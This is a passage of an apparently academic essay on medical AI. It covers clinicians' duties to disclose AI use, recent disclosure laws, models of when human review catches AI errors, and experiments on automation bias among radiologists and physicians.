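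Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that they are not, at least for decision support that does not keep learning after release. Hatherley rejects four arguments for disclosure, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy.

Supporters of the argument from risk say that patients should hear about a tool's biases and its failures in new settings. Hatherley argues that hospitals should instead restrict an unreliable tool or stop using it, because asking patients to accept the danger shifts responsibility away from the people who could fix it. Hatherley also sees a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to disclose their own implicit biases.

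The argument from autonomy concerns values that developers build into software. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments likely to extend life over those likely to preserve its quality, and some patients would choose differently. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows about them can still reach a shared decision with the patient. This reply depends heavily on the doctor's competence, because a doctor who has never learned what the system optimises can't correct for it in conversation, and the patient doesn't know to ask.

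On materiality, Hatherley argues that patients' preferences do not determine what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but gay doctors would have no duty to disclose their sexuality. Hatherley adds that a reasonable patient would not share people's irrational distrust of algorithms that outperform humans.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tool's error rate affects the quality of its advice and a doctor's sexuality does not. Distrusting the tool is also irrational only if it performs well for patients like the one being treated. Cohen gives the example of a mammography system trained on too few African-American women, and suggests that doctors might need to tell patients from underrepresented groups that the system's advice could be less accurate for them.

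*Materiality and practicality* (2024), a reply to Hatherley, agrees that upfront disclosure of AI use should not be mandatory but raises a democratic objection. If most people want to know whether their doctor uses AI, that may be reason enough for a legislature to require disclosure. The legislature would not have to prove that doctors who don't disclose have wronged anyone, much as it can require ingredient lists on food.

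The claim that AI is just another input also has critics. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* notes that AI tools often lack explanations and consistent proof of benefit, usually prompt an action, and almost always reach clinicians without their asking. The last difference seems important because a doctor who looks up a journal article has chosen the source and can judge it, whereas an employer may push an alert onto every screen in the hospital.

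Hatherley's most persuasive point is that a hospital could use disclosure as an excuse, telling patients about a poor tool and then claiming that they had accepted the risk. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London similarly argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Bioethics Today) that consent cannot make deficient care permissible. Yet this hardly justifies withholding notice, since a law can require notice and also state that giving it is no defence to a negligence claim.

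### Refusing AI or getting a second opinion

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued that patients should be able to insist on a diagnosis and treatment plan from a physician alone, though not on equipment free of AI. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023) defends this mainly as a political right. A patient may rationally fear, for example, that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, and refusal lets them act on that fear. Such a right would require disclosure, since patients cannot refuse something they do not know about.

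Hatherley objects that patients also have rational fears about insurers managing their care, yet have no right to opt out of that. Hospitals would have to run parallel services without AI, which could take money from other patients. The cost may be modest now where human reading already exists and few patients opt out, as at NHS Grampian, but it will rise as more services depend on AI. Radiologists who seldom read scans without AI may also lose skill, so readings for patients who opt out would get worse each year.

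*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* suggests weighing a patient's refusal by the interest behind it, such as keeping health information from an outside vendor or avoiding a model that may not have been validated in the patient's population. Patients have a weaker claim to decide which tools a clinician may use in their own reasoning.

Ploug and Holm acknowledge that a right to refuse AI has limits. Refusing avoids the AI's errors without correcting them, and the patient loses any benefit from the AI. They also expect patients to give up the right in practice as those benefits grow. They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which a different, independent AI system could provide. This would be cheap, but two systems trained on similar images could miss the same tumour, so buying from a second vendor would not guarantee independence. Patients also tend to seek second opinions when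 they have some reason for doubt, and a woman with an all-clear letter has no such reason.

### What laws and regulators now require

Most of the new rules require notice, and few require permission.

Texas Senate Bill 1188 (Texas Legislature), which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and disclose its use to their patients. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, reports civil penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, but notes that the law doesn't specify how to disclose AI use.

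A second Texas law, House Bill 149, has applied since January 2026. The FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*|

 text requires a clear and conspicuous notice in plain language, no later than the date of the first service, and allows the provider to supply it through a hyperlink. A patient who never follows the link has still received the disclosure. Lawyers could also argue about the law's reach. It applies where AI is "used in relation to" care, but Pierce reads it as covering systems that the patient interacts with, which would include a chatbot and probably not a mammography tool.

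Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required messages about a patient's clinical information to disclose when generative AI wrote them and to explain how to reach a person. Neither notice is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Like the FDA's exemption for decision support, the law relies on a clinician's review but does not require any test of whether the clinician would catch a mistake.

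In *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients* (2026), Alberta's medical regulator, CPSA, instructs clinicians to inform patients whenever they use AI, explain its role, benefits, risks and limitations, and obtain "meaningful consent where appropriate". CPSA leaves clinicians to judge when consent is appropriate.

| Rule | What it demands | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
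| Texas SB 1188 | Notice of AI use in diagnosis | No set form or timing |
| Texas HB 149 | Notice by the date of first service | May cover only AI that patients interact with; can come later in an emergency |
| California AB 3030 | Notice on AI-written clinical messages | Does not apply after review by a licensed provider |
| Alberta guidance | Notice and explanation, with consent in some cases | Does not define those cases |
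| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Notice to workers and their representatives before employers use a high-risk system on them | Gives workers no right to decline |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice to people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them | Leaves out systems that are high-risk only as medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation, on request, of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision | Covers only Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure, and decisions with serious adverse effects |

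The EU's duties to individuals therefore leave out much of medicine. Software that triages emergency patients is on the Annex III list, so Article 26(11) will require notice once the high-risk duties apply. A mammography tool is high-risk as a medical device rather than through Annex III, so neither Article 26(11) nor Article 86 covers it. National law can fill the gap, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

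### One mammogram under each test

Suppose an AI tool gives a woman's mammogram a low score, the radiologist agrees, and the screening service tells her that all is well. A year later she learns that she has cancer and that software helped to read the scan.

A patient who sued because she was not told about the use of AI would probably lose under the physician-based test, which judges doctors by what their peers usually disclose. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that patients are rarely told when AI contributes to a finding. But several US health systems have begun to mention AI in their imaging consent forms. If that becomes normal, doctors who say nothing will find it harder to defend themselves.

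She has a better argument under the patient-based test. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* treats AI's influence as material when its output is a reason for deciding on follow-up, as the low score may have been. But she would also need to show that a prudent woman would have refused the AI reading, and that refusing would have spared her the harm. The MASAI trial, in which AI support raised cancer detection, weakens her case on both points. In a state that limits consent to invasive procedures, she may have no claim.

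The patient would have a stronger case if the software had replaced one of two human readers, because she could then compare it to a substitute surgeon. Mello and colleagues would count the seriousness of a missed cancer in favour of telling her, but would also give much weight to whether the service offered a reading without AI. Texas SB 1188 and the Alberta guidance would entitle her to be told about the software, though the Texas law does not specify when. By contrast, *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* describes public information in Northern Ireland that treats patients' consent to AI as implied.

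Now suppose the tool flags a spot that the radiologist thinks is harmless, and the service recommends a needle biopsy. The woman must decide whether to have an invasive procedure, and the disagreement between the radiologist and the software is directly relevant to her decision. Consent law works much better in this case. It protects patients more when an AI flags something than when it misses something, even though a missed cancer is usually the greater harm.

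### People who cannot refuse

An unconscious patient cannot read a notice or give consent, so the law presumes that they would want emergency treatment. It is reasonable to extend that presumption to AI with good evidence behind it, but harder to justify doing so for a tool that the hospital is still trying out. US rules on emergency research offer a possible model. They allow researchers to test treatments for life-threatening conditions without individual consent if they meet strict requirements, which include consulting the community the patients will come from, announcing the study publicly and having an independent committee monitor the data. A hospital could take similar steps before it introduces AI in its emergency department.

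Passengers agree to a flight when they buy a ticket, but they do not evaluate the plane's automatic systems. Boeing had not told even the 737 MAX pilots about the system that brought down two aircraft. Pedestrians do not give this limited consent to automated cars. If automated cars needed the consent of everyone they might hit, one objector could keep them off the road, and the same would be true of human drivers.

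Other safeguards can serve some of the purposes of consent. Cohen discusses seven reasons philosophers give for requiring consent, including protection from harm, trust, autonomy and freedom from another person's arbitrary control. Independent testing and a power to withdraw dangerous systems can protect pedestrians. A public licensing body that must give reasons for its decisions makes the developer's power less arbitrary, and publishing accident data gives people grounds for trust. Autonomy is much harder to protect without consent. A vote or a public consultation gives people a voice in the decision, but they still bear the risk if the decision goes against them.

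Majorities can also approve risks that fall mainly on other people. Automated cars might reduce total deaths while increasing the danger to cyclists, who gain little from cars that are safer for their occupants. A regulator should therefore consider who is at risk as well as the total number of deaths, and consult those groups. It could also require the developer to compensate victims without making them prove negligence.

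Hospitals have the same problem with some of their infrastructure. Spector-Bagdady and London point out that patients and clinicians typically can't opt out of sepsis warnings built into the medical record. They argue that a health system should establish that its AI is safe, effective and fair, and only then decide which uses require individual consent.

### Consent by the operator

Operators take on a risk too, because they may have to answer for an AI's mistakes. Mello's slide presentation *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a bedside nurse, Ms. Dee, whose hospital uses a sepsis tool called VitalSign. It scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts her when the predicted risk reaches 25%. Nurses previously screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler calculator.

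If the hospital expects Dee to catch VitalSign's errors, she needs to know how many sepsis cases never reach the 25% threshold, how many alerts are false and which kinds of patient the developer did not test it on. She also needs to know whether she must still screen everyone herself. Otherwise she may stop screening because the software seems to do it for her, and later find that the hospital holds her responsible for the patients the software missed.

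Liability is harder to explain, because courts are still deciding how to treat injuries related to software. But the hospital can tell her whether its insurance covers her when she follows an alert and when she overrides one, and whether its contract with the developer leaves the hospital to pay for the software's errors. Testing her with some deliberately wrong outputs would show whether she understands the software's limits. Her capacity also includes having few enough patients that she has time to check the outputs.

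The nurse's agreement also has to be voluntary, which is difficult when she could lose her job for refusing. Article 26(7) of the AI Act would not help much, because it gives workers notice but no right to decline. It also applies to workers "subject to" a high-risk system, a phrase that better fits software that rates nurses than software that advises them.

A hospital could reasonably object that it cannot let each nurse choose which tools to use, since patients on the same ward would then get different care. It could still let Dee decline responsibility for the check without letting her ignore the alerts. She would have to respond to VitalSign's alerts, but could say without penalty that she has too many patients to look for the cases it misses, or that it is behaving strangely and someone should switch it off. The hospital would then have to find someone else to check or go back to screening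 at the start of each shift. US aviation rules give captains similar authority by making the pilot in command responsible for determining whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

Even if Dee freely accepts the responsibility, she accepts it only for herself. Her patients have not agreed to rely on an overloaded nurse, and the hospital still owes them a check that somebody has the time and skill to carry out.

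## Models of when a human check catches errors

A hospital that owes its patients a working human check needs a way to tell whether it has one. Researchers have proposed conditions that an overseer must meet, but these don't specify how well the overseer has to perform. The hospital can work that out with simple arithmetic from the error rates of the AI and the person.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

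Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the outcome. A broken stop button, or an objection that colleagues ignore by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
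- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. This knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any available action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

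Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions. They treat it as something that helps a person meet the conditions, and they doubt that an incompetent overseer could meet them. But a skilled radiologist with only ten seconds per scan still has poor epistemic access.

Philosophers usually require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An employer who gives overseers no time or information therefore also removes the grounds for blaming them. People seem to feel this too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

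Some measures help with one condition but damage another. Overseers who must file a report on every override may pay closer attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that these overseers may also let a bad output stand because they can't easily explain what is wrong with it. Conflicting duties can also distort overseers' intentions. A radiologist who oversees a tool and has a daily quota of scans has a reason to agree with the tool.

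### Dividing up the oversight

One person rarely has the power and information to deal with every kind of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the task, which includes the AI and the people using it, from the oversight of that task. It divides oversight into real-time work on individual outputs, systemic work on patterns across many cases, and compliance work that enforces rules and contracts.

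The main example is a tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist can override a wrong result for one patient. A clinical safety officer watches for trends across patients, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups. One person may fill several of these roles.

The faulty sepsis model described earlier needed systemic oversight, because only someone who compared alerts with eventual diagnoses across the hospital could see that it was failing. More training for bedside staff would not have filled that gap. However, dividing oversight can diffuse responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

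Employers can also use Sterz and colleagues' framework to ask whether an overseer has access to the relevant information, can notice it and interpret it correctly, is able to act, and has enough time to do so. But a hospital could answer all of these questions in writing and still not know whether its overseers catch 60% of errors or 20%. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how effective oversight must be in a particular setting.

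### How oversight can excuse a bad tool

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, which an agency can get around with a nominal human sign-off. Others require that people be free to depart from the software's advice. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight but do not define it. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide any of these protections, and that the promise of oversight makes officials and the public comfortable with tools they should reject.

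One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a software score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court said the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, defendants are exposed to the errors that worried the court.

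Green also describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green puts more of the blame on the chief, who chose the system, and the vendors, who supplied it. Green instead proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval before it can use the algorithm.

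Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some settings and better design can help. In one design, the software offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. Limiting the person to the set made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

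Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. They list nine roles, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process and preserving jobs. They agree with Green that lawmakers often add people carelessly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists ignore how people and machines behave in combination, and the paper recommends regulating that combination.

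The roles of a human check other than catching errors matter less when an error can kill, because a patient with sepsis gains little from a check that respects their dignity but misses errors. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly when officials defend a poor tool by pointing to the human who checks it. It applies much less to AI-supported mammography, because the MASAI trial tested radiologists and software together, which is the kind of evidence Green wants.

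### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator can similarly protect the reputation of a technology and its builders by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control.

Newspapers blamed human error for the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the operators needed to know the water level, which the control room had no direct indicator for. Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

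The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear-cut case. Its software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's built-in safety features. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that the safety driver was also looking down shortly before the impact and that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She had the power to brake, but whether anyone could have stayed attentive in that job is a question about self-control, in Sterz and colleagues' sense.

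Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines focused on the manufacturer and its software. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known.

Experiments on blame support a limited version of Elish's idea. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. Most oversight failures involve errors by both, because an overseer's error is usually a failure to catch the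 machine's.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four vignette studies with about 1,800 participants. When a bank's lending team made a harmful mistake and nobody knew who had caused it, participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, if the other member was an AI rather than a person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. The studies involved loans, and nobody's licence or liberty was at stake.

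*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability towards the people who make and sell the AI. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement allows the human to do. The conditions for effective oversight could help a court or employer decide this, although Sterz and colleagues caution against using their definition of responsibility as a legal one.

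### The break-even point

Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right ones. In every 100 cases, review removes 100 × *e* × *c* errors and adds 100 × (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It lowers the total only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In 1,000 cases with *e* = 5% and *f* = 3%, the AI alone makes 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects 60% of them removes 30 but also makes 3% of the 950 right answers wrong, which adds 28.5. The total is 48.5, barely better than the AI alone. A reviewer who corrects 20% removes 10 errors and leaves 68.5. At these rates, the reviewer has to correct more than 57% of the AI's errors to reduce the total number of errors.

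The task gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil:

| AI error rate | Share of errors corrected | AI errors left | Errors added by review | Total with review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 50 |
| 5% | 20% | 40 | 28.5 | 68.5 | 50 |
| 1% | 60% | 4 | 29.7 | 33.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 10 |

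If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error but wrongly overrides 3% of the right answers nearly triples the total number of errors. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors reduces the total only if they wrongly override fewer than about 0.6% of its right answers.

Under this formula, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. An employer can check this from a sample of overrides with known outcomes, without estimating *e*, *c* and *f* separately. The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. This is always true when there are only two possible answers, but a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses could replace one wrong answer with another. The formula also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

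Counting errors is misleading if some are much worse than others. Suppose that every AI error is a missed cancer, which does 10 units of harm, and every wrong override is a needless recall, which does 1. With a 5% error rate, the AI alone does 500 units of harm. The reviewer who corrects 20% of errors reduces this to 428.5, despite raising the number of errors from 50 to 68.5. With a 1% error rate, the reviewer who corrects 60% reduces the harm from 100 units to 69.7.

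A wrong override matters more when overriding means dismissing an alarm, because it can mean a missed cancer. In the English study of Google's mammography tool, specialists avoided about 3,900 needless recalls but dismissed 93 cancers, a ratio of roughly 42 to 1. The trade is worthwhile only if dismissing one of those cancers does less harm than 42 needless recalls. The true ratio may be more favourable to the specialists, since the tool had often marked the wrong part of the breast and a recall might not have found the cancer.

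### Should people override a more accurate system?

Some people argue that a person should never override a system more accurate than they are. Green comes close to this view for decisions that need little discretion, arguing that a trustworthy algorithm should do most of the work and that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Green also cites evidence that judges often depart from risk scores in harmful ways, such as by detaining people the software recommended releasing.

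The break-even formula supports this view for routine disagreements. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer disagrees with it in 4%, at least three-quarters of the disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes. Unless the harms differ greatly, the reviewer should defer in most disagreements.

However, the formula does not include the reviewer's overall accuracy, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still reduce its errors. Suppose a radiologist working alone would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the AI would make 50. She overrides the AI only when she has information it lacks, such as that a shadow on the scan is a scar from last year's biopsy. If she overrides it 12 times and is right 9 times, she corrects 9 errors and introduces 3, so the total falls from 50 to 44.

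The AI's error rate can also change. If a new scanner raises it from 1% to 20%, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% of the AI's right answers needs to correct only 12% of its wrong ones to fix as many errors as they introduce. A rule against overrides would prevent these corrections just when review became useful. A better rule would allow overrides only in the kinds of cases where they have been right often enough, and let anyone report a suspected fault in the system as a whole.

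### Sensitivity and suspicion

In practice, *c* and *f* tend to rise and fall together, because a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also rejects more good answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a reviewer's level of suspicion from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Cases with errors give more on average, but some good answers still look worse than some bad ones. The reviewer rejects any answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate *H* is the share of bad answers rejected, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of good answers rejected. Here *H* is *c* and *F* is *f*.

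Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. The reviewer who corrects 60% of errors with 3% false alarms has a *d′* of 0.25 + 1.88, or 2.13. The one who corrects 20% has a *d′* of −0.84 + 1.88, or 1.04. A reviewer who rejects answers at random has a *d′* of zero, however many errors they catch.

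Telling staff to distrust the AI may only lower their threshold for rejecting its advice, which raises hits and false alarms together. Raising *d′* takes better information, more skill or more time. The threshold still matters, because the best one depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer with a *d′* of 2.13 introduces more errors than she catches when she rejects 3% of good answers. If she rejected only one good answer in 1,000, she would catch about 17% of the AI's errors, but reviewing 1,000 cases would reduce the total number of errors only from 10 to 9.3.

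### When the reviewer and the AI share evidence

The same theory applies when a person and an AI tool both look for a problem, such as a cancer on a scan. If their evidence is independent and they combine it as well as possible, the square of their combined *d′* equals the sum of the squares of their individual *d′* values.

Gan and Gan give an example in which people have a *d′* of 1.65 and the tool has a *d′* of 2.5. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the people alone detect 50% of problems, and the tool alone would detect about 80%. Their squared *d′* values add up to 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96, so together they have a *d′* of 2.99 and detect 91% of problems.

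If the people have no evidence beyond what the tool already uses, they add nothing and detection stays at 80%. If the random variation in their evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the tool's, the standard formula for combining two correlated signals gives a detection rate of only about 82%. So a skilled radiologist may add little if she looks at the same image as the tool and finds the same scans difficult. She is more useful if she also has the patient's history, earlier scans or physical examination results that the tool did not use.

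Seeing the AI's answer first can create overlap between the person's judgement and the AI's. Sterz and colleagues note that a high risk score draws people's attention to information that agrees with it. Recording a judgement before seeing the score helps keep the two separate.

To measure the problem, Gan and Gan suggest that an employer test people without the tool, the tool alone, and both together on the same cases. If the squared *d′* of the pair is less than the sum of the other two squared values, people are either duplicating the tool's evidence or failing to use it well, perhaps because they defer to it. The test measures the combined loss but not how much comes from each cause.

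### How a better tool can weaken its backup

Gan and Gan's main model lets the reviewer's skill change, whereas the calculations so far treat it as fixed. In the model, an organisation uses people and an automated checker to look for the same kind of error. Each period, it decides how much routine work to keep for human practice and how much training to buy. Human skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation bears the full harm of every missed error, foresees the loss of skill, and makes the choices that minimise its total expected cost.

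When the checker is very good, extra human skill prevents few errors while the checker is working. The skill would help during a failure, but in the model a working period has only a 3% chance of being followed by one. Practice also means giving up the speed of automation. With the best checker, the drawbacks of practice outweigh its benefits, so the organisation stops it entirely.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
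|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are illustrations from a simulation, not measured failure rates. Gan and Gan chose the parameters, and a period in the simulation has no fixed length. Field studies have found that people perform worse unaided after using automation, but they do not isolate this mechanism.

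In the long run, an organisation still misses the fewest errors with the best checker, 8.8% against 15.0% with the least informative one. But during failures it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the least informative. How much that matters depends on whether the work can wait. A screening service could hold its mammograms for a day until the software is running again, whereas a hospital ward can't postpone its sepsis cases.

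A regulator could require a minimum level of error detection when the checker fails. In the model, a 50% minimum adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Liability also affects how much skill an organisation keeps. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears all the harm from errors detects 50% of them when the checker first fails, compared with 23% for one that bears only 30% of the harm.

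How much skill an organisation needs in reserve depends on how fast skill fades and how long retraining takes. Suppose it loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have 1 unit of skill left in the last period before the training helps, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 units.

### Accepting more false alarms

An organisation whose checker has just failed can also lower its threshold and treat more cases as suspicious. With the best checker, Gan and Gan's organisation has a squared *d′* of 0.73, of which 0.25 comes from basic evidence that needs no special training and 0.48 from its remaining skill. Its *d′* is therefore about 0.854.

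Rearranging the formula for sensitivity gives *z*(*H*) = *d′* + *z*(*F*). With *d′* at 0.854 and 5% false alarms, *z*(*H*) is 0.854 − 1.645 = −0.791, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 21.5%. At 20% false alarms, it is 0.854 − 0.842 = 0.012, or about 50.5%. Gan and Gan report 50.6%, and the difference comes from rounding. The hit rate more than doubles although skill, as measured by *d′*, stays the same.

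The rarer the errors are, the more false alarms there are for each extra error caught. If 10 women in a group of 1,000 have cancer, the change would find about 3 more cancers and produce about 150 more false alarms. A hospital might accept that for a few days if it has enough staff to examine the extra women. If it doesn't, the false alarms could delay care for the women who do have cancer.

All of this assumes that the organisation knows the checker has failed. The sepsis model kept producing alerts while it missed most cases, so nobody had a reason to lower the threshold. Gan and Gan therefore recommend regularly testing the checker on new cases from current work. The model of human checks also assumes that errors are no more common during a failure, which would be wrong if, for example, a faulty update both disabled the checker and introduced errors. It leaves out situation awareness,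 so a person who takes over mid-task may do worse than it predicts.

Small tests of unaided detection are imprecise. With 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25. A test of that size can distinguish a team that would catch half of errors from one that would catch 90%, but it can't detect the skill lost in one period. A hospital could pool its radiologists' results for a more precise estimate, but the pooled estimate would not show which radiologists needed more practice.

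## Experiments with wrong AI advice

The value of a human check depends largely on what people do when the AI's advice is wrong. A hospital can't wait for enough real errors to find out, so experimenters mix deliberately wrong advice with correct advice, give both to professionals and score their decisions.

The measured harm of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors get 80% of cases right with correct advice, 60% with no advice and 45% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their score by 35 points compared with correct advice, but by only 15 compared with no advice. The other 20 points are the benefit of correct advice over no advice. A hospital deciding whether to use a tool needs to know the 15-point harm and the 20-point benefit separately, but several of the best-known experiments measured only the 35-point difference.

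### Early evidence from cockpits and mammograms

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Half of the 80 students had the computer. The experimenters warned these students that it could be wrong and told them that their gauges were always right.

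Across 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action on six others. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with the computer missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. They made these errors even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were.

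The students with the computer gave more correct responses over all 100 events, 88.7 against 83.7, although the paper's abstract reports that the unaided students did better at monitoring. On these scores, the computer would have had to fail on roughly one event in five before the students did better without it, assuming they kept trusting it as much.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that when pilots described their decisions afterwards, they often falsely remembered seeing signs that confirmed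 the fire. An accident investigator who relies on a pilot's account could therefore wrongly conclude that the pilot had checked the other indicators.

The best-known medical example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps determine what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

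| Radiologists | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, although the last row describes only five people. The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so nobody can tell how much the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy. Not every wrong category is dangerous. A radiologist who chose a 4 instead of a 5 made an error by this count, but both categories normally lead to a biopsy.

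Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS screen readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. These results come from a test set that the researchers had deliberately filled with errors.

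### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether wrong AI advice misleads doctors who have studied the weaknesses of AI and can choose whether to consult it. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

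Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources or both. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the model's recommendations unaltered and 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

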